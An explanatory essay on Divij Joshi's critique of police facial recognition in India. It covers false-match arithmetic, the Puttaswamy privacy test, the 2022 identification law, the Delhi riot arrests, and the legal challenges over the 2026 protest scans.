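# Divij Joshi's critique of facial recognition and predictive policing in India

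## Joshi's work and the police systems it addresses

Divij Joshi is an Indian lawyer and researcher who studies how public bodies in India use software to make or shape decisions about people. His central criticism is that the state has adopted such software with almost no law to govern it, and police facial recognition is one of his leading examples. Facial recognition software turns a face image into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Indian police use it to look for suspects and, increasingly, to scan crowds. His work also covers predictive policing, which uses past crime data to estimate where crime will occur or who will be involved.

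Joshi made this criticism in December 2020, when launching a website called the AI Observatory. Joshi told the Mozilla Foundation, the American non-profit whose fellowship supported the project, that the "development of these systems is taking place in a regulatory vacuum", with too little regard for transparency, accountability and democratic control. Joshi was referring to government software in general. Mozilla applied the harsher word "extralegal" to the police when describing the Observatory's case study on facial recognition.

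A vacuum is an absence of rules, whereas "extralegal" implies that the police need a legal authority they do not have. A police chief could accept that there is a vacuum but deny that the police are acting extralegally, on the view that officers may use any tool that no statute forbids. Whether that view is correct depends on constitutional law, particularly a 2017 judgment of the Indian Supreme Court.

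Joshi earned a law degree in Bangalore in 2016 and then joined a litigation practice in Bombay, according to Bot Populi's author profile. Joshi was a research fellow at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi think tank, before the Mozilla fellowship, which the Takshashila Institution's profile dates to 2019–20. In 2026 Joshi completed a doctorate at University College London on how digital platforms and the spread of data collection are changing the way the Indian state governs. Joshi is now a Research Fellow in Digital Societies at ODI Global, a London think tank, according to POINT's speaker profile.

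### The AI Observatory and the later papers

The Observatory covers automated decision-making systems, meaning software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people. Its first part is a database of more than 70 such systems used by Indian public agencies. Mozilla cites predictive policing in Delhi, smart-city systems in Bengaluru and welfare algorithms in Telangana as examples. This range matters to Joshi's argument because it puts a police face search in the same class as a program that screens welfare claims.

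The second part analyses harms, including surveillance and profiling, dispossession, and discrimination. Besides police facial recognition, its case studies cover Samagra Vedika, a system that Mozilla says locked people out of welfare they needed, and Aarogya Setu, the Covid-19 contact-tracing app, which produced opaque decisions about who could travel where. The third part proposes remedies. Joshi names two, legally required transparency and accountability, which would let citizens and independent watchdogs find out when a system goes wrong and hold agencies and companies responsible.

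Joshi launched the site at an online event with the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. The first example of government automation in the announcement on Hasgeek's *'Automated Republic'* was "crime-mapping for 'predictive policing'". The panellists included Vidushi Marda, a lawyer then at the free-expression group Article 19. Her separate work on facial recognition is more detailed than anything Joshi has published on it.

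Joshi's most developed legal argument is in *Automated Administration*, a 2022 book chapter that hardly mentions the police. It applies Indian administrative law to the selection of tax returns for scrutiny, the removal of duplicate names from voter rolls, and the detection of fraud in public health insurance. But the chapter defines its subject broadly enough to include policing. It covers both software that triggers an action directly and software whose output a human official then acts on. Police normally describe face matches as the second kind.

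Joshi argues that a human signature on the final decision should not protect it from legal scrutiny, and the voter-roll case shows why. Election officials used software to compare voter lists with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity database, and to find duplicates. In Telangana, some three million people reportedly lost their place on the rolls. Joshi reasons from the numbers and the timetable that officials could not have weighed each case and probably just accepted the software's results, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The argument applies to police officers who review possible face matches only if they, too, have little time or reason to disagree with the software, and the chapter contains no evidence on whether they do.

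*AI governance in India* (2024), a study in political economy, marks a shift in Joshi's emphasis. It argues that Indian policy treats data about citizens as raw material for industry, leaves the harms largely to self-regulation, and hands public functions to private suppliers. Its one pointed claim about policing is that recent amendments to the law on identifying criminals had the "clear intention" of reducing legal challenges to facial recognition. This differs somewhat from the 2020 complaint of a legal vacuum, which suggested that legislators had neglected the subject, whereas the 2024 paper describes them as deliberately making the technology easier to use. Both can be true if a statute widens what the police may collect but doesn't limit how they search it.

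### How a face search works

A facial recognition program first locates a face in an image and corrects for its size and angle. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. Engineers train the network on many labelled photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, the program calculates a score for how close their templates are.

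The score measures resemblance, and the operator must choose a threshold for what counts as a match. With a low threshold, the system finds more of the people it should find but also produces more false matches, in which it treats two different people as the same person. A high threshold has the opposite effect. Some police systems instead show an officer a ranked list of the closest candidates, which has somebody at the top even when the person in the photograph is not in the database.

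In JURIST, a legal news and commentary site, Jauhar and Vipra (2022) distinguish two uses of facial recognition. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the software checks the claim against a single template, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. In one-to-many identification, the software compares an unknown face with every template in a database. The person in the image has not claimed an identity and may not know about the search.

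One-to-one checks and database searches also differ in how likely they are to produce a false match. Suppose the chance of a false match in any single comparison is f, the database holds n templates, and the comparisons are independent. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With an illustrative f of one in a million, a one-to-one check would wrongly accept an impostor once in a million attempts on average, while a search of a million templates would have about a 63% chance of returning at least one wrong person.

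Live scanning of a crowd multiplies the comparisons again. If cameras capture 10,000 passers-by and the software compares each of them with a watchlist of 1,000 people, it makes ten million comparisons. At the same error rate, about ten innocent people will match somebody on the list. An accuracy figure from verification is therefore a poor guide to how a police search will perform. Researchers at the Vidhi Centre, whose work the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised, single out live one-to-many recognition as the surveillance use of the technology. Their papers are separate from those of Joshi, who previously held a post at the centre.

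### The national proposal

On 28 June 2019, India's National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), which manages national crime data under the Home Ministry, invited bids for a nationwide one-to-many system called the Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS). The bureau presented it as a way to identify criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies. The Centre for Internet & Society noted that the bureau had defined the work broadly, as the "supply, installation and commissioning of hardware and software at NCRB".

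In a 2020 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Marda described a plan to match images from CCTV cameras, newspapers and police raids against records in the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), the database that links India's police stations. *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, by the Delhi digital-rights group SFLC.in, notes that the Delhi police's crime-mapping system also draws on CCTNS.

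The choice of database affects what a match means. CCTNS holds police station records, including complaints, arrests and investigations that never led to a conviction, so a correct match may show only that the police once recorded the person's name. AFRS would also have added a new function to records that officers had gathered for other reasons. Marda warned of "mission creep", more often called function creep, in which a system is used for purposes beyond the one that justified it.

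CCTV mattered most among the image sources because a link to live cameras would turn a tool for investigating known crimes into one for watching public places. Nachiappan (2020), in *AI and Facial Recognition in India*, reported that NCRB officials said they would use images only where the footage formed part of a crime. The bureau later said it would leave CCTV out of the project. That assurance would rule out continuous scanning by the national system, but it would do less to limit searches after the event, because an officer can save a still from a recording and submit it like any other photograph. It also did not bind the state and city forces that run their own systems.

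Police were already using facial recognition in a large and politically charged investigation while the national system was still out to tender. On 12 March 2020, the Home Minister, Amit Shah, told the lower house of parliament that the government had used facial recognition to find those responsible for the recent riots in Delhi. Nachiappan called the disclosure unexpected and seemingly off the cuff.

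### What the police use now

It is unclear whether AFRS itself was running in late 2026. This matters less than it would have in 2019, because local forces adopted facial recognition without waiting for it. Punjab's police had already begun to use a system from Staqu, a start-up based in Gurugram, that searches digitised criminal records by face. DFRLab's *The global AI industry is intensifying mass surveillance in India* (2020), an opinion piece from a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, counted at least 17 police departments that were using the technology or proposing to. Two years later Jauhar and Vipra reported that police in almost twenty states had deployed some form of it. Because the first count includes proposals, deployment probably grew more than the two figures suggest.

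Recent uses go beyond searching old photographs. SFLC.in's *Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance in India*, a 2025 survey, describes police in Pune and Mumbai monitoring the Ganesh Chaturthi processions with AI-equipped cameras. Pune's police confirmed more than 800,000 alerts, and the system flagged around 250 people for past criminal records or suspicious activity. These figures give an idea of how many alerts a force may generate for each person flagged, but they don't give an error rate, because the cameras analysed behaviour as well as faces. The government has publicised its surveillance of another mass gathering that year as a safety measure that could help find lost visitors among a crowd of some ten million in a day.

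Using facial recognition at protests is harder to defend on that ground. In July 2026, Delhi's police used live facial recognition at Jantar Mantar, the city's best-known protest site, and identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records, according to OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026). That source is an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, which is weak evidence for such a large number. If the figure is right, it counts people whom the software linked to police files, but it does not show that every link was correct or that the police were looking for any of them.

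Others have independently reached Joshi's conclusion. *Use of Facial Recognition Technologies for Law Enforcement* (2025), which compares India with the European Union and the United States, also finds a "regulatory vacuum" in India, though it judges the law insufficient in all three places. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) describes a framework of soft guidelines, data protection rules and an ethics bill that parliament has not enacted. According to the article, nothing in this framework obliges an agency to disclose a system or to assess its impact before deploying it. The vacuum of 2020 therefore remained in the spring of 2026, at least for duties specific to AI, although general constitutional law still applied.

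### The Puttaswamy test

The constitutional standard comes from *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, in which nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held in August 2017 that the constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. Two of their six opinions set out conditions that the state must meet before it interferes with the right, which is why commentators disagree about the number of conditions. Lawful Legal's *Algorithmic Policing in India* lists three, while an essay on the LSE blog lists four.

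Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of the nine judges, gave three conditions. The first is legality, which means that a law must justify the interference. He took this from the text of Article 21, under which the state may deprive a person of life or personal liberty only according to procedure established by law. The second is need, which means that the state must need the interference for a legitimate aim, such as national security or the prevention of crime. He tied this to Article 14's guarantee of equality, which Indian courts read as a bar on arbitrary state action.

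The third condition is proportionality, which Chandrachud described as a rational connection between the aim and the means. The Court adopted a stricter test in its 2018 judgment on Aadhaar, which requires that a measure serve its aim, go no further than necessary and not harm rights more than its benefits justify.

Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul, writing alone, listed similar requirements of law, legitimate aim and proportion, and added that the action must be "necessary in a democratic society". He also set a fourth condition, procedural guarantees against abuse. Together, the two opinions show that five of the nine judges supported the first three conditions. Only Kaul's opinion supports the fourth in the 2017 judgment, which makes it the easiest for a government lawyer to contest.

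## Whether any law authorises police facial recognition

The argument that police facial recognition is unlawful in India has three premises. The first is that a face search interferes with the privacy of the people whose faces the software reads. The second, from the Puttaswamy test, is that the state may interfere with privacy only under a law. The third is that no law authorises the police to run face searches. If all three hold, the practice is unlawful however effective or accurate it is.

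Joshi's texts contain only part of this argument. The 2020 remark about a "regulatory vacuum" is close to the third premise, but it was not specifically about the police. *AI governance in India* discusses privacy and constitutional limits on the state, but it does not apply the Supreme Court's conditions to a face search. The full argument comes from others. In *View*, Marda (2020) wrote that facial recognition is by definition a threat to privacy, that the 2017 judgment set conditions for any such threat, and that a legal basis for police use "does not exist". Rahim (2026), a Communist member of the upper house of parliament, made much the same argument to the Supreme Court in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, after Delhi's police scanned faces at the Jantar Mantar protest in July 2026.

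### Whether a face search interferes with privacy

The police dispute the first premise. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta represented them in a Delhi High Court case about the filming of the same protest. According to The News Minute's *Explained*, Mehta denied that the recording was surveillance. He argued that officers routinely record protests at Jantar Mantar to keep order, and that hundreds of protesters film the site and post the videos themselves.

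This is a fair reply to a complaint about ordinary cameras, but a protester's video does not identify the strangers in it. An opinion article in ThePrint compares the software's map of a face to a fingerprint or an iris scan rather than a photograph. Marda adds that the Supreme Court expressly extended the right to privacy to public places, so people do not give it up by going to a protest.

In an affidavit to the Supreme Court, quoted in Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, the police also denied that the system would "create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual present". That may be true of what the system stores. But to check whether a passer-by is in the database, the software must make a template of their face and compare it, so it also processes the faces of people with no record. The dispute is therefore about whether making a template and then discarding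 it counts as an interference. Rahim contends that even momentary processing does. The Supreme Court has not decided the point, but Rahim's view seems better, since otherwise the police could scan anyone, anywhere, without legal justification as long as they deleted the results quickly.

### The Cabinet note and the missing-children order

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the Home Ministry what law supported the AFRS, the proposed national facial recognition system. The ministry first cited a Cabinet note from 2009, ten years before the tender for the system. Marda replied that a Cabinet note is "a document of procedure, not law". Ministers can use such a note to approve a project and its budget, but the legality condition requires a law.

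Delhi's police had a more specific basis for using facial recognition. In January 2018 the Delhi High Court, in *Sadhan Haldar*, directed them to use it to find missing children. That order can justify searching for missing children, but it does not give the police a general power to search for other people. Marda says that their use of the technology grew to include monitoring peaceful protests "without any legal oversight".

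According to Rahim's petition, the police said in 2022, in response to a freedom-of-information request, that they generally restricted the system to missing persons, "heinous cases" and the identification of dead bodies. That use is wider than the High Court's direction, which did not cover serious crime, but narrower than the police's later practice. Scanning the entrances to a protest is outside all three categories unless the police are looking for someone in connection with a heinous case.

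### General police powers and the order of June 2022

The ordinary law of policing may also authorise facial recognition. Officers have statutory duties to prevent and investigate crime, and no legislature lists every tool they may use. An officer needs no special statute to compare a suspect's photograph with an album of known offenders, so a defender of facial recognition can argue that a faster comparison doesn't need one either.

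SFLC.in says that the Code of Criminal Procedure and the state police acts do not contemplate "continuous, automated, or biometric surveillance". A wide enough police power could cover a technology the statute does not mention, but Indian courts have read police surveillance powers narrowly. Rahim relies on *Malak Singh v. State of Punjab and Haryana* (1981), in which the Supreme Court allowed discreet surveillance of habitual or potential offenders on recorded grounds of suspicion. A search for one named suspect might meet that condition, but a live scan does not, because the police have no ground for suspecting most of the people whose faces they process.

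In 2025 the Home Ministry gave a different answer to Saket Gokhale, an opposition member of parliament's upper house who had asked about the legal basis of the Delhi system. The ministry said the system ran under a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022. The News Minute reports that the order allows the police to use facial recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals".

The police wrote the 2022 standing order themselves, and Rahim argues that an executive instruction of this kind is not the "valid law" that the 2017 judgment requires. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Kharak Singh* (1963), when it struck down a rule that let the police visit suspects' homes at night, partly because the rule was a departmental instruction with no statute behind it. The order may still be useful as an internal limit, since it tells officers whom they may look for, but it could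 satisfy the legality condition only if a statute gave the police power to make it.

Rahim says that Delhi's standing orders on protests cover permission for assemblies, their conduct and their dispersal, but that none of them authorises officers to collect biometric data from the people who attend.

### The identification law of 2022

The strongest candidate for a law authorising police facial recognition is the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022, because parliament passed it and it deals with biometric records. It replaced the Identification of Prisoners Act 1920. According to its long title, the Act provides for taking measurements of "convicts and other persons" to identify people and investigate crimes, and for preserving the records (Ministry of Home Affairs, *The criminal procedure (identification) act, 2022*, 2022).

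The Act defines "measurements" broadly. The definition, reproduced in lawx.in's *Section 2 of The criminal procedure (identification) act, 2022* (2022), includes fingerprints, palm prints, footprints, "photographs, iris and retina scan", "physical, biological samples and their analysis", and behavioural attributes such as signatures and handwriting. It does not mention facial recognition. The phrase "their analysis" more naturally refers only to the samples, which come immediately before it, but a government lawyer could argue that it refers to everything in the list, so that turning a photograph into a template counts as analysing it. Project 39A, an Indian criminal justice research group, discusses the phrase under biological samples and criticises the word "analysis" as vague.

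Section 4 helps the police more, because it makes the NCRB the national keeper of the records and empowers it to "process such record with relevant crime and criminal records" and to share them with any law enforcement agency, according to the text on lawx.in. Comparing a stored photograph with a still from a crime scene could reasonably count as such processing. The NCRB keeps the records for 75 years from the date of collection. If a person with no earlier conviction is released without trial, discharged or acquitted, the authorities must destroy that person's record once all legal remedies are exhausted, unless a court or magistrate directs otherwise.

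A face search compares a stored photograph of a known person with a new image of someone the police want to identify. The Act plainly covers many of the stored photographs, but whether it covers the new image depends on whose measurements the police may take. Rahim lists people convicted of or arrested for an offence, people whom a magistrate has ordered to give security for good behaviour, and people in preventive detention. The list omits section 5, which lets a magistrate order any person to give measurements if that would help an investigation or proceeding. But such an order applies to a particular person, and no provision lets the police take measurements from a whole crowd, as a camera at the entrance to a protest would.

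The Act therefore gives some support to a search that starts from evidence of a crime. If officers already hold an image of a suspect, they can argue that they obtained it under their investigative powers and compared it with photographs that the Act allows the state to keep. The Act gives much less support to live scanning, in which the police collect new images from people they have no power to measure.

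Not all the stored photographs were collected under this law either. A 2019 Indian Express investigation, summarised by The News Minute, found that Delhi's police were searching three sets of images, including pictures of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" that officers had compiled from footage of protests. Unless those people had been arrested or a magistrate had made an order, neither the 1920 Act nor its successor would cover keeping their pictures in a police database.

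### Joshi's reading of the change

Joshi's claim of a "clear intention" to reduce legal challenges to facial recognition evidently concerns this Act, although the 2024 paper refers to amendments to the "Identification of Criminals Act". India has no Act of that name, and parliament replaced the 1920 law rather than amending it.

Joshi's evidence is the timing, since parliament changed the law while the central government and local police forces were buying large facial recognition systems. The text of the Act adds some support, because section 4 lets the NCRB, the same body that invited bids for the AFRS, process and share records. Such a system needs a central store of photographs that the bureau may lawfully process.

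But none of this proves what parliament intended. Joshi cites no ministerial speech, debate or committee paper, and in its published reasons for the Bill the government referred to modern techniques for recording body measurements but did not name facial recognition. The definition also covers iris scans, biological samples and handwriting, which suggests that the drafters wanted to modernise police identification in general. The Hindu's *Explained* reports that Delhi's police were already matching faces against photographs taken under the 1920 law, so they did not need the new Act to begin doing so.

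The government's later behaviour also fits poorly with Joshi's reading. When Gokhale asked for the legal basis in 2025, the Home Ministry cited the police order rather than the Act. It would probably have cited the Act if ministers had designed it to protect facial recognition from legal challenge. Joshi's inference about motive is plausible, and the Act does make face databases easier to defend, but the evidence is not strong enough to call that motive "clear".

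### The data protection exemptions

Joshi's criticism of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 is better supported. *AI governance in India* says the Act "substantially waters down rights over personal data", exempts various kinds of government processing and lets the central government exempt more.

Most of the Act's duties, and people's rights to see, correct and erase their data, do not apply when an organisation processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. The government can also exempt a whole state agency from the Act by notification, on grounds that include state security and public order. A person whose face the police have scanned would therefore have little chance of using the Act to find out what data the police hold or to make them delete it.

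These exemptions release the police from obligations but do not authorise facial recognition, so the power to scan faces has to come from elsewhere. In The News Minute's summary, the Act lets agencies process data without consent for "functions authorised by law", which presupposes a separate source of authority. The exemptions make the absence of that authority matter more. Rahim argues that because the data law protects people so little against the police, the safeguards must be in whatever law permits the surveillance, and that no such law exists. Joshi's criticism is about government data processing in general, and the paper does not apply it to police face searches.

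### The cases in court

S.Q. Masood, a social activist in Hyderabad, brought an early challenge to police facial recognition. Police stopped him on his way home from work during the pandemic and asked him to remove his mask. He refused, and they photographed him anyway, according to JURIST's *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology* (2022). Masood tried to find out what legal basis the police had, then petitioned the Telangana High Court. The Hindu's *Plea against use of facial recognition technology* reports that he asked the court to suspend police use of the technology, arguing that no law backed it.

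In January 2022 the court issued notice to the state government and Hyderabad's police commissioner, which required them to respond but did not decide the case. The court does not appear to have ruled since. Rahim's petition of July 2026 discusses the case law on surveillance at length but cites no judgment from Telangana.

Biometric Update's *Indian Supreme Court turns away challenges to prisoner biometrics, EC Aadhaar collection* reports that the Supreme Court refused to admit a public interest petition against the 2022 Act from the Internet Freedom Foundation and a police accountability group. Two students then challenged the Act in the Delhi High Court, which sought the government's response in February 2026, according to ThePrint's *Delhi HC seeks Centre’s stand on plea against criminal law* (2026). If the students succeed, the police would lose their best statutory basis for holding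 the photographs they compare faces against.

The 2026 protest cases raise the legality argument most directly. The Cockroach Janta Party, a youth movement, had led a long sit-in at Jantar Mantar over exam irregularities. Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, complained to the Delhi High Court that police had filmed protesters continuously since 20 June, even while they ate, rested and sought medical help, and had threatened to send the pictures to their parents and colleges. Mehta called the petition "luxury litigation". The judges asked whether any standard operating procedure governed policing at protest sites.

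Rahim went to the Supreme Court at the end of July. He mainly asks for an order stopping the police from using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until parliament passes a law authorising it. Alternatively, he asks the Court to require a data protection impact assessment before each deployment. That would give up much of the legality argument, since the police could keep scanning crowds without a statute as long as they completed an assessment first.

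The Supreme Court issued notice to the central government and Delhi's police commissioner on 13 August, as Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reported, and joined the petition to earlier ones. CarbonCopy's *SC to Examine Delhi Police's Use of Facial Recognition Tech During Protests* (2026) identifies one of these as Ghosh's.

The police replied in an affidavit that they had used the system as a "legitimate and proportionate" way to keep public order and prevent crime. They added that the NCRB holds the biometrics of people with criminal records in compliance with statutory provisions. This defends the database but does not identify a law that allows the police to scan people walking past the camera, most of whom are not in the database.

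At the hearing on 18 August, counsel for the petitioners told the judges that there was "no law" and "no framework". Mehta answered that the system "only captures hardened criminals" and that officers verify a match in the field before they act (LiveLaw, 2026). Chief Justice Surya Kant suggested that a committee might first give an opinion, which the Court could then examine. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* notes that the Court had not ruled on whether the technology was lawful.

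The Supreme Court did not do so on 1 September either, when it ended the criminal cases against the student protesters. It used Article 142 of the constitution, which lets it make any order needed for "complete justice", and said the order was not a precedent. But it made an exception for the 2,873 people whom the police had identified by facial recognition and described as having serious criminal records. According to IANS's *SC quashes FIRs over July 20-25 student protests across country* (2026), the police may register a single criminal complaint against them, limited to bodily harm and destruction of property.

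Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* reports that the police had earlier said investigators would examine only those on the same list of 2,873 whose records involved serious offences. This implies that some of the records did not. The Court has thus let the police act on the results of a face search before deciding whether they had any legal power to run the search.

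## Whether the intrusion is proportionate and the matches accurate

If parliament passed a law expressly allowing the police to run face searches, the objection about legality would disappear. The police would still have to show that each use had a legitimate aim, served that aim, was the least intrusive way to do so and did more good than harm.

Joshi has said little about either question. The 2020 statement to the Mozilla Foundation mentions "democratic control, justice and self-determination" as concerns about government software in general. Neither that statement nor *AI governance in India* gives an error rate for facial recognition or weighs the benefits of a face search against its drawbacks. The arguments about proportionality and accuracy come from other lawyers, journalists and campaigners.

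Marda, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, points to a 2019 ruling in which the Bombay High Court held that the state cannot simply invoke law and order or security, but must demonstrate that its action meets the test. Delhi's police have done little to demonstrate this. They admitted making no privacy impact assessment before adopting facial recognition, according to the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Indian news site The Wire.

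### Tracing a missing child

Nobody disputes the aim of finding missing children, and the intrusion can be small. Delhi's police connected their software to a database of missing and found children. If officers compare a photograph from the parents with pictures of children already in care, they don't need to scan anyone in the street.

It is less clear that the software works. The Hindu's *Explained* recounts that in 2018 the police told the Delhi High Court the software was 2% accurate, which they called "not good". By 2019 the figure had fallen below 1%, and the Ministry of Women and Child Development acknowledged that the system could not reliably tell boys from girls. In January 2019 the judges called it "most unacceptable" that the software had not helped to solve a single missing-child case. But the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias,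 and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, credits Delhi's police with using the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the police identified children without closing their cases.

Press reports do not define the 2% "accuracy" figure, but in context it seems to mean the share of missing children whom the police managed to find. Critics have applied it to criminal suspects. GIGA (2021), a paper from a German research institute, says that the police used software with an accuracy of 2% or less to recognise more than 1,900 people as rioters, which could mislead readers into thinking that 98% of those people were innocent.

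A success rate differs from a false-match rate, which is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. If the police search for 1,000 children and find 20, their success rate is 2%, whether the software suggested no wrong children or thousands. A search can fail because the child is not in the database or because the photograph is several years old. The confusion between boys and girls is better evidence of false matches, though it does not show how common they were. The Delhi figures are therefore a good reason to doubt that the software was suitable for finding children, but they do not show how often it would wrongly identify someone as a criminal suspect.

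### Searching for a suspect

Police looking for a named suspect already have a reason to suspect that person, so searching footage from the relevant place and time could well be proportionate if the crime is serious and ordinary enquiries have failed. It is riskier to start with an unknown face on film and use the software to identify it, because a false match can make a suspect of someone with no connection to the crime.

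Delhi's police disclosed in 2022 that they treat matches above 80% similarity as positive and lower-scoring matches as "false positive" results that need corroborative evidence. Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* noted that The Economic Times had misread this as 80% accuracy. A similarity score does not show how many matches are correct, because that also depends on the images and the database. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a confidence score may not correspond to the true probability of a match.

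Critics often compare Delhi's threshold with a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, which ran Amazon's software at its default setting of 80% and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for law enforcement. The comparison gives some cause for concern, but suppliers can scale their scores differently, so 80% on Delhi's system may be stricter or looser than 80% on Amazon's. The corroboration rule is more troubling than the threshold, because the police ask for further evidence only below 80% and so imply that a higher score is enough on its own. They may also keep investigating people who score lower, and The Hindu's *Explained*, by two staff of the Internet Freedom Foundation, warns that this could draw in people who only share family features with a suspect.

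Innefu Labs, which supplies facial recognition to Delhi's police, advertises 99.7% accuracy. The police did not give The Wire an accuracy rate in response to several freedom-of-information requests. The best independent tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Federation of American Scientists summarises results up to March 2026. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million comparisons, the leading program missed a true match between two police mugshots about once in 500 attempts. A leading program missed about one in 30 when matching a picture from a kiosk camera with visa photographs.

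Street footage is harder still to match, because people do not face the camera and the resolution is often low. NIST also found that programs performed worse on South Asian faces than on Eastern European ones. The chief scientist of one face recognition company estimates that performance differs between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5 in practice, well below some of NIST's ratios. But because Indian police search mostly South Asian faces, test results averaged over many countries probably still somewhat overstate how well the software would work in India.

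### The Delhi riot arrests

After the riots in north-east Delhi in February 2020, the police used facial recognition in more than 750 of 758 cases, by their own account, and presented the results as evidence. The Home Minister told parliament that the software had identified 1,922 perpetrators. The Pulitzer Center's article compares that number with 2,619 arrests and concludes that the software identified at least 73% of the people arrested. This assumes that the police arrested everyone the software identified. The Caravan counts 137 arrests that resulted from facial recognition over the following year, so the true share may be far lower.

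The investigation looks most closely at the killing of Ratan Lal, a head constable, for which the police charged 29 people. The investigating officer told the reporters that the police had identified all of the accused with image-enhancement and facial recognition software. One of them, whom the reporters call Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail before a court granted him bail. His lawyer says the man throwing stones in a bystander's video wore a black shirt and a white jacket, but street footage shows Ali in a different-coloured shirt and no jacket. Another man, "Mohammed", spent about two years in jail. He says the person the police picked out is at least five inches taller than he is, and that the police relied mainly on a white shirt and black trousers.

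The reporters conclude that the police arrested both men solely because of facial recognition matches. The evidence is serious but doesn't quite establish that. Much of it comes from the defence, and the courts that granted bail in several of the cases left the reliability of the footage to be decided at trial. Some identifications reportedly relied on clothing or on a view from behind, which a face-matching program cannot use, so officers may have made some of the mistakes. The investigation also cites reports that more than 80% of the riot cases heard so far ended in acquittal or discharge. Prosecutions can fail for many reasons besides a wrong match, so this figure isn't the software's error rate.

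The lack of other checks is easier to document. The reporters examined court papers for at least 50 accused and found that the police had not held an identification parade for any of them. In a parade, a witness tries to pick the suspect out from similar-looking people. Under national police guidance, parades should be held without delay, although that guidance dates from 2024. The prosecutor told the High Court that the use of the enhancement software was "sufficient to establish" identity. The police did not answer the reporters' questions. A face search to investigate a killing can be proportionate, but it is hard to say the same of keeping someone in jail for years on a match that no witness has confirmed.

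### Scanning a protest

When police scan thousands of faces at a protest to find a few people, even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 100 are on a watchlist, and the software detects 90% of those 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900. The police receive 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are correct.

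More generally, let p be the share of the crowd on the watchlist, d the share of those people whom the software detects, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is very small, this share depends heavily on f. In the example, if f falls from 1% to 0.1%, about 47% of alerts are correct, and if it falls to 0.01%, about 90% are correct.

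The Week (2026) reported that police installed four facial recognition units at entry and exit points at Jantar Mantar in July 2026, after clashes during a march on parliament. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Police Deploys Facial Recognition System at Jantar Mantar Protest Site* (2026), police sources said the system was for wanted criminals, absconders and "historysheeters" (people on whom the police keep files because of their past) who might "infiltrate the protest", and not for ordinary protesters.

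At least 25 of the 2,873 people whom the software matched with police records were in jail at the time, Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported in September. Sankpal's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw* (2026) links the finding to an Indian Express investigation. According to Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, the 25 came from a sample of 205 flagged people whose names were checked against police, jail and court records. Unless the records were wrong, about 12% of the sample could not have been at the protest.

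This is the nearest thing to an independent Indian evaluation from 2025 or 2026, but the 205 may not be typical of the full list. The Hindi news outlet Patrika (2026) reports that some of them were accused of murder or rape, and people facing such charges are more likely to be in jail. However, the true share of wrong matches in the sample is probably above 12%, because the check could expose a false match only if the software had picked a prisoner. If we assume that a quarter of the people it might wrongly name were in jail, and that it was equally likely to pick prisoners and free people, 25 impossible matches would imply about 100 false matches among the 205.

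Even a correct match would not show that someone took part in the violence. Open Magazine's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites* reported that the police were still investigating whether the people identified had done so. Someone with a criminal record has the same right to attend a peaceful protest as anyone else. The police could have used a shorter watchlist, limited to people wanted for arrest, or searched footage of the violence afterwards. Keeping order is a legitimate aim, but the police have not shown why those measures would have been inadequate, so the scan looks unnecessary on the evidence so far.

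The intrusion affects everyone who walks past the cameras. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests* argues that live facial recognition treats every person as a potential suspect. It describes a video of a screen inside a police van that appears to show protesters' pictures and names beside a match probability, but concedes that the clip is too short to show whether the police were identifying ordinary protesters or only people on a watchlist.

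Some people change their behaviour because of police facial recognition. The Daily Star's *India's use of facial recognition tech during protests causes stir* reported that the artist Rachita Taneja covered her face to avoid it during the 2019–20 citizenship protests. Her case does not show how many others covered their faces or stayed at home. A Delhi police official answered such worries by saying, "I'm only catching targeted people," but protesters cannot check that assurance.

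### Deterrence and arrests

The police say the benefits justify the intrusion. An officer told The Week that the system at Jantar Mantar was "a strong deterrent". In The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*, a special commissioner called facial recognition a "game-changer" for finding wanted criminals. But other Delhi officers told The Hindu that their software could at best narrow the list of suspects slightly.

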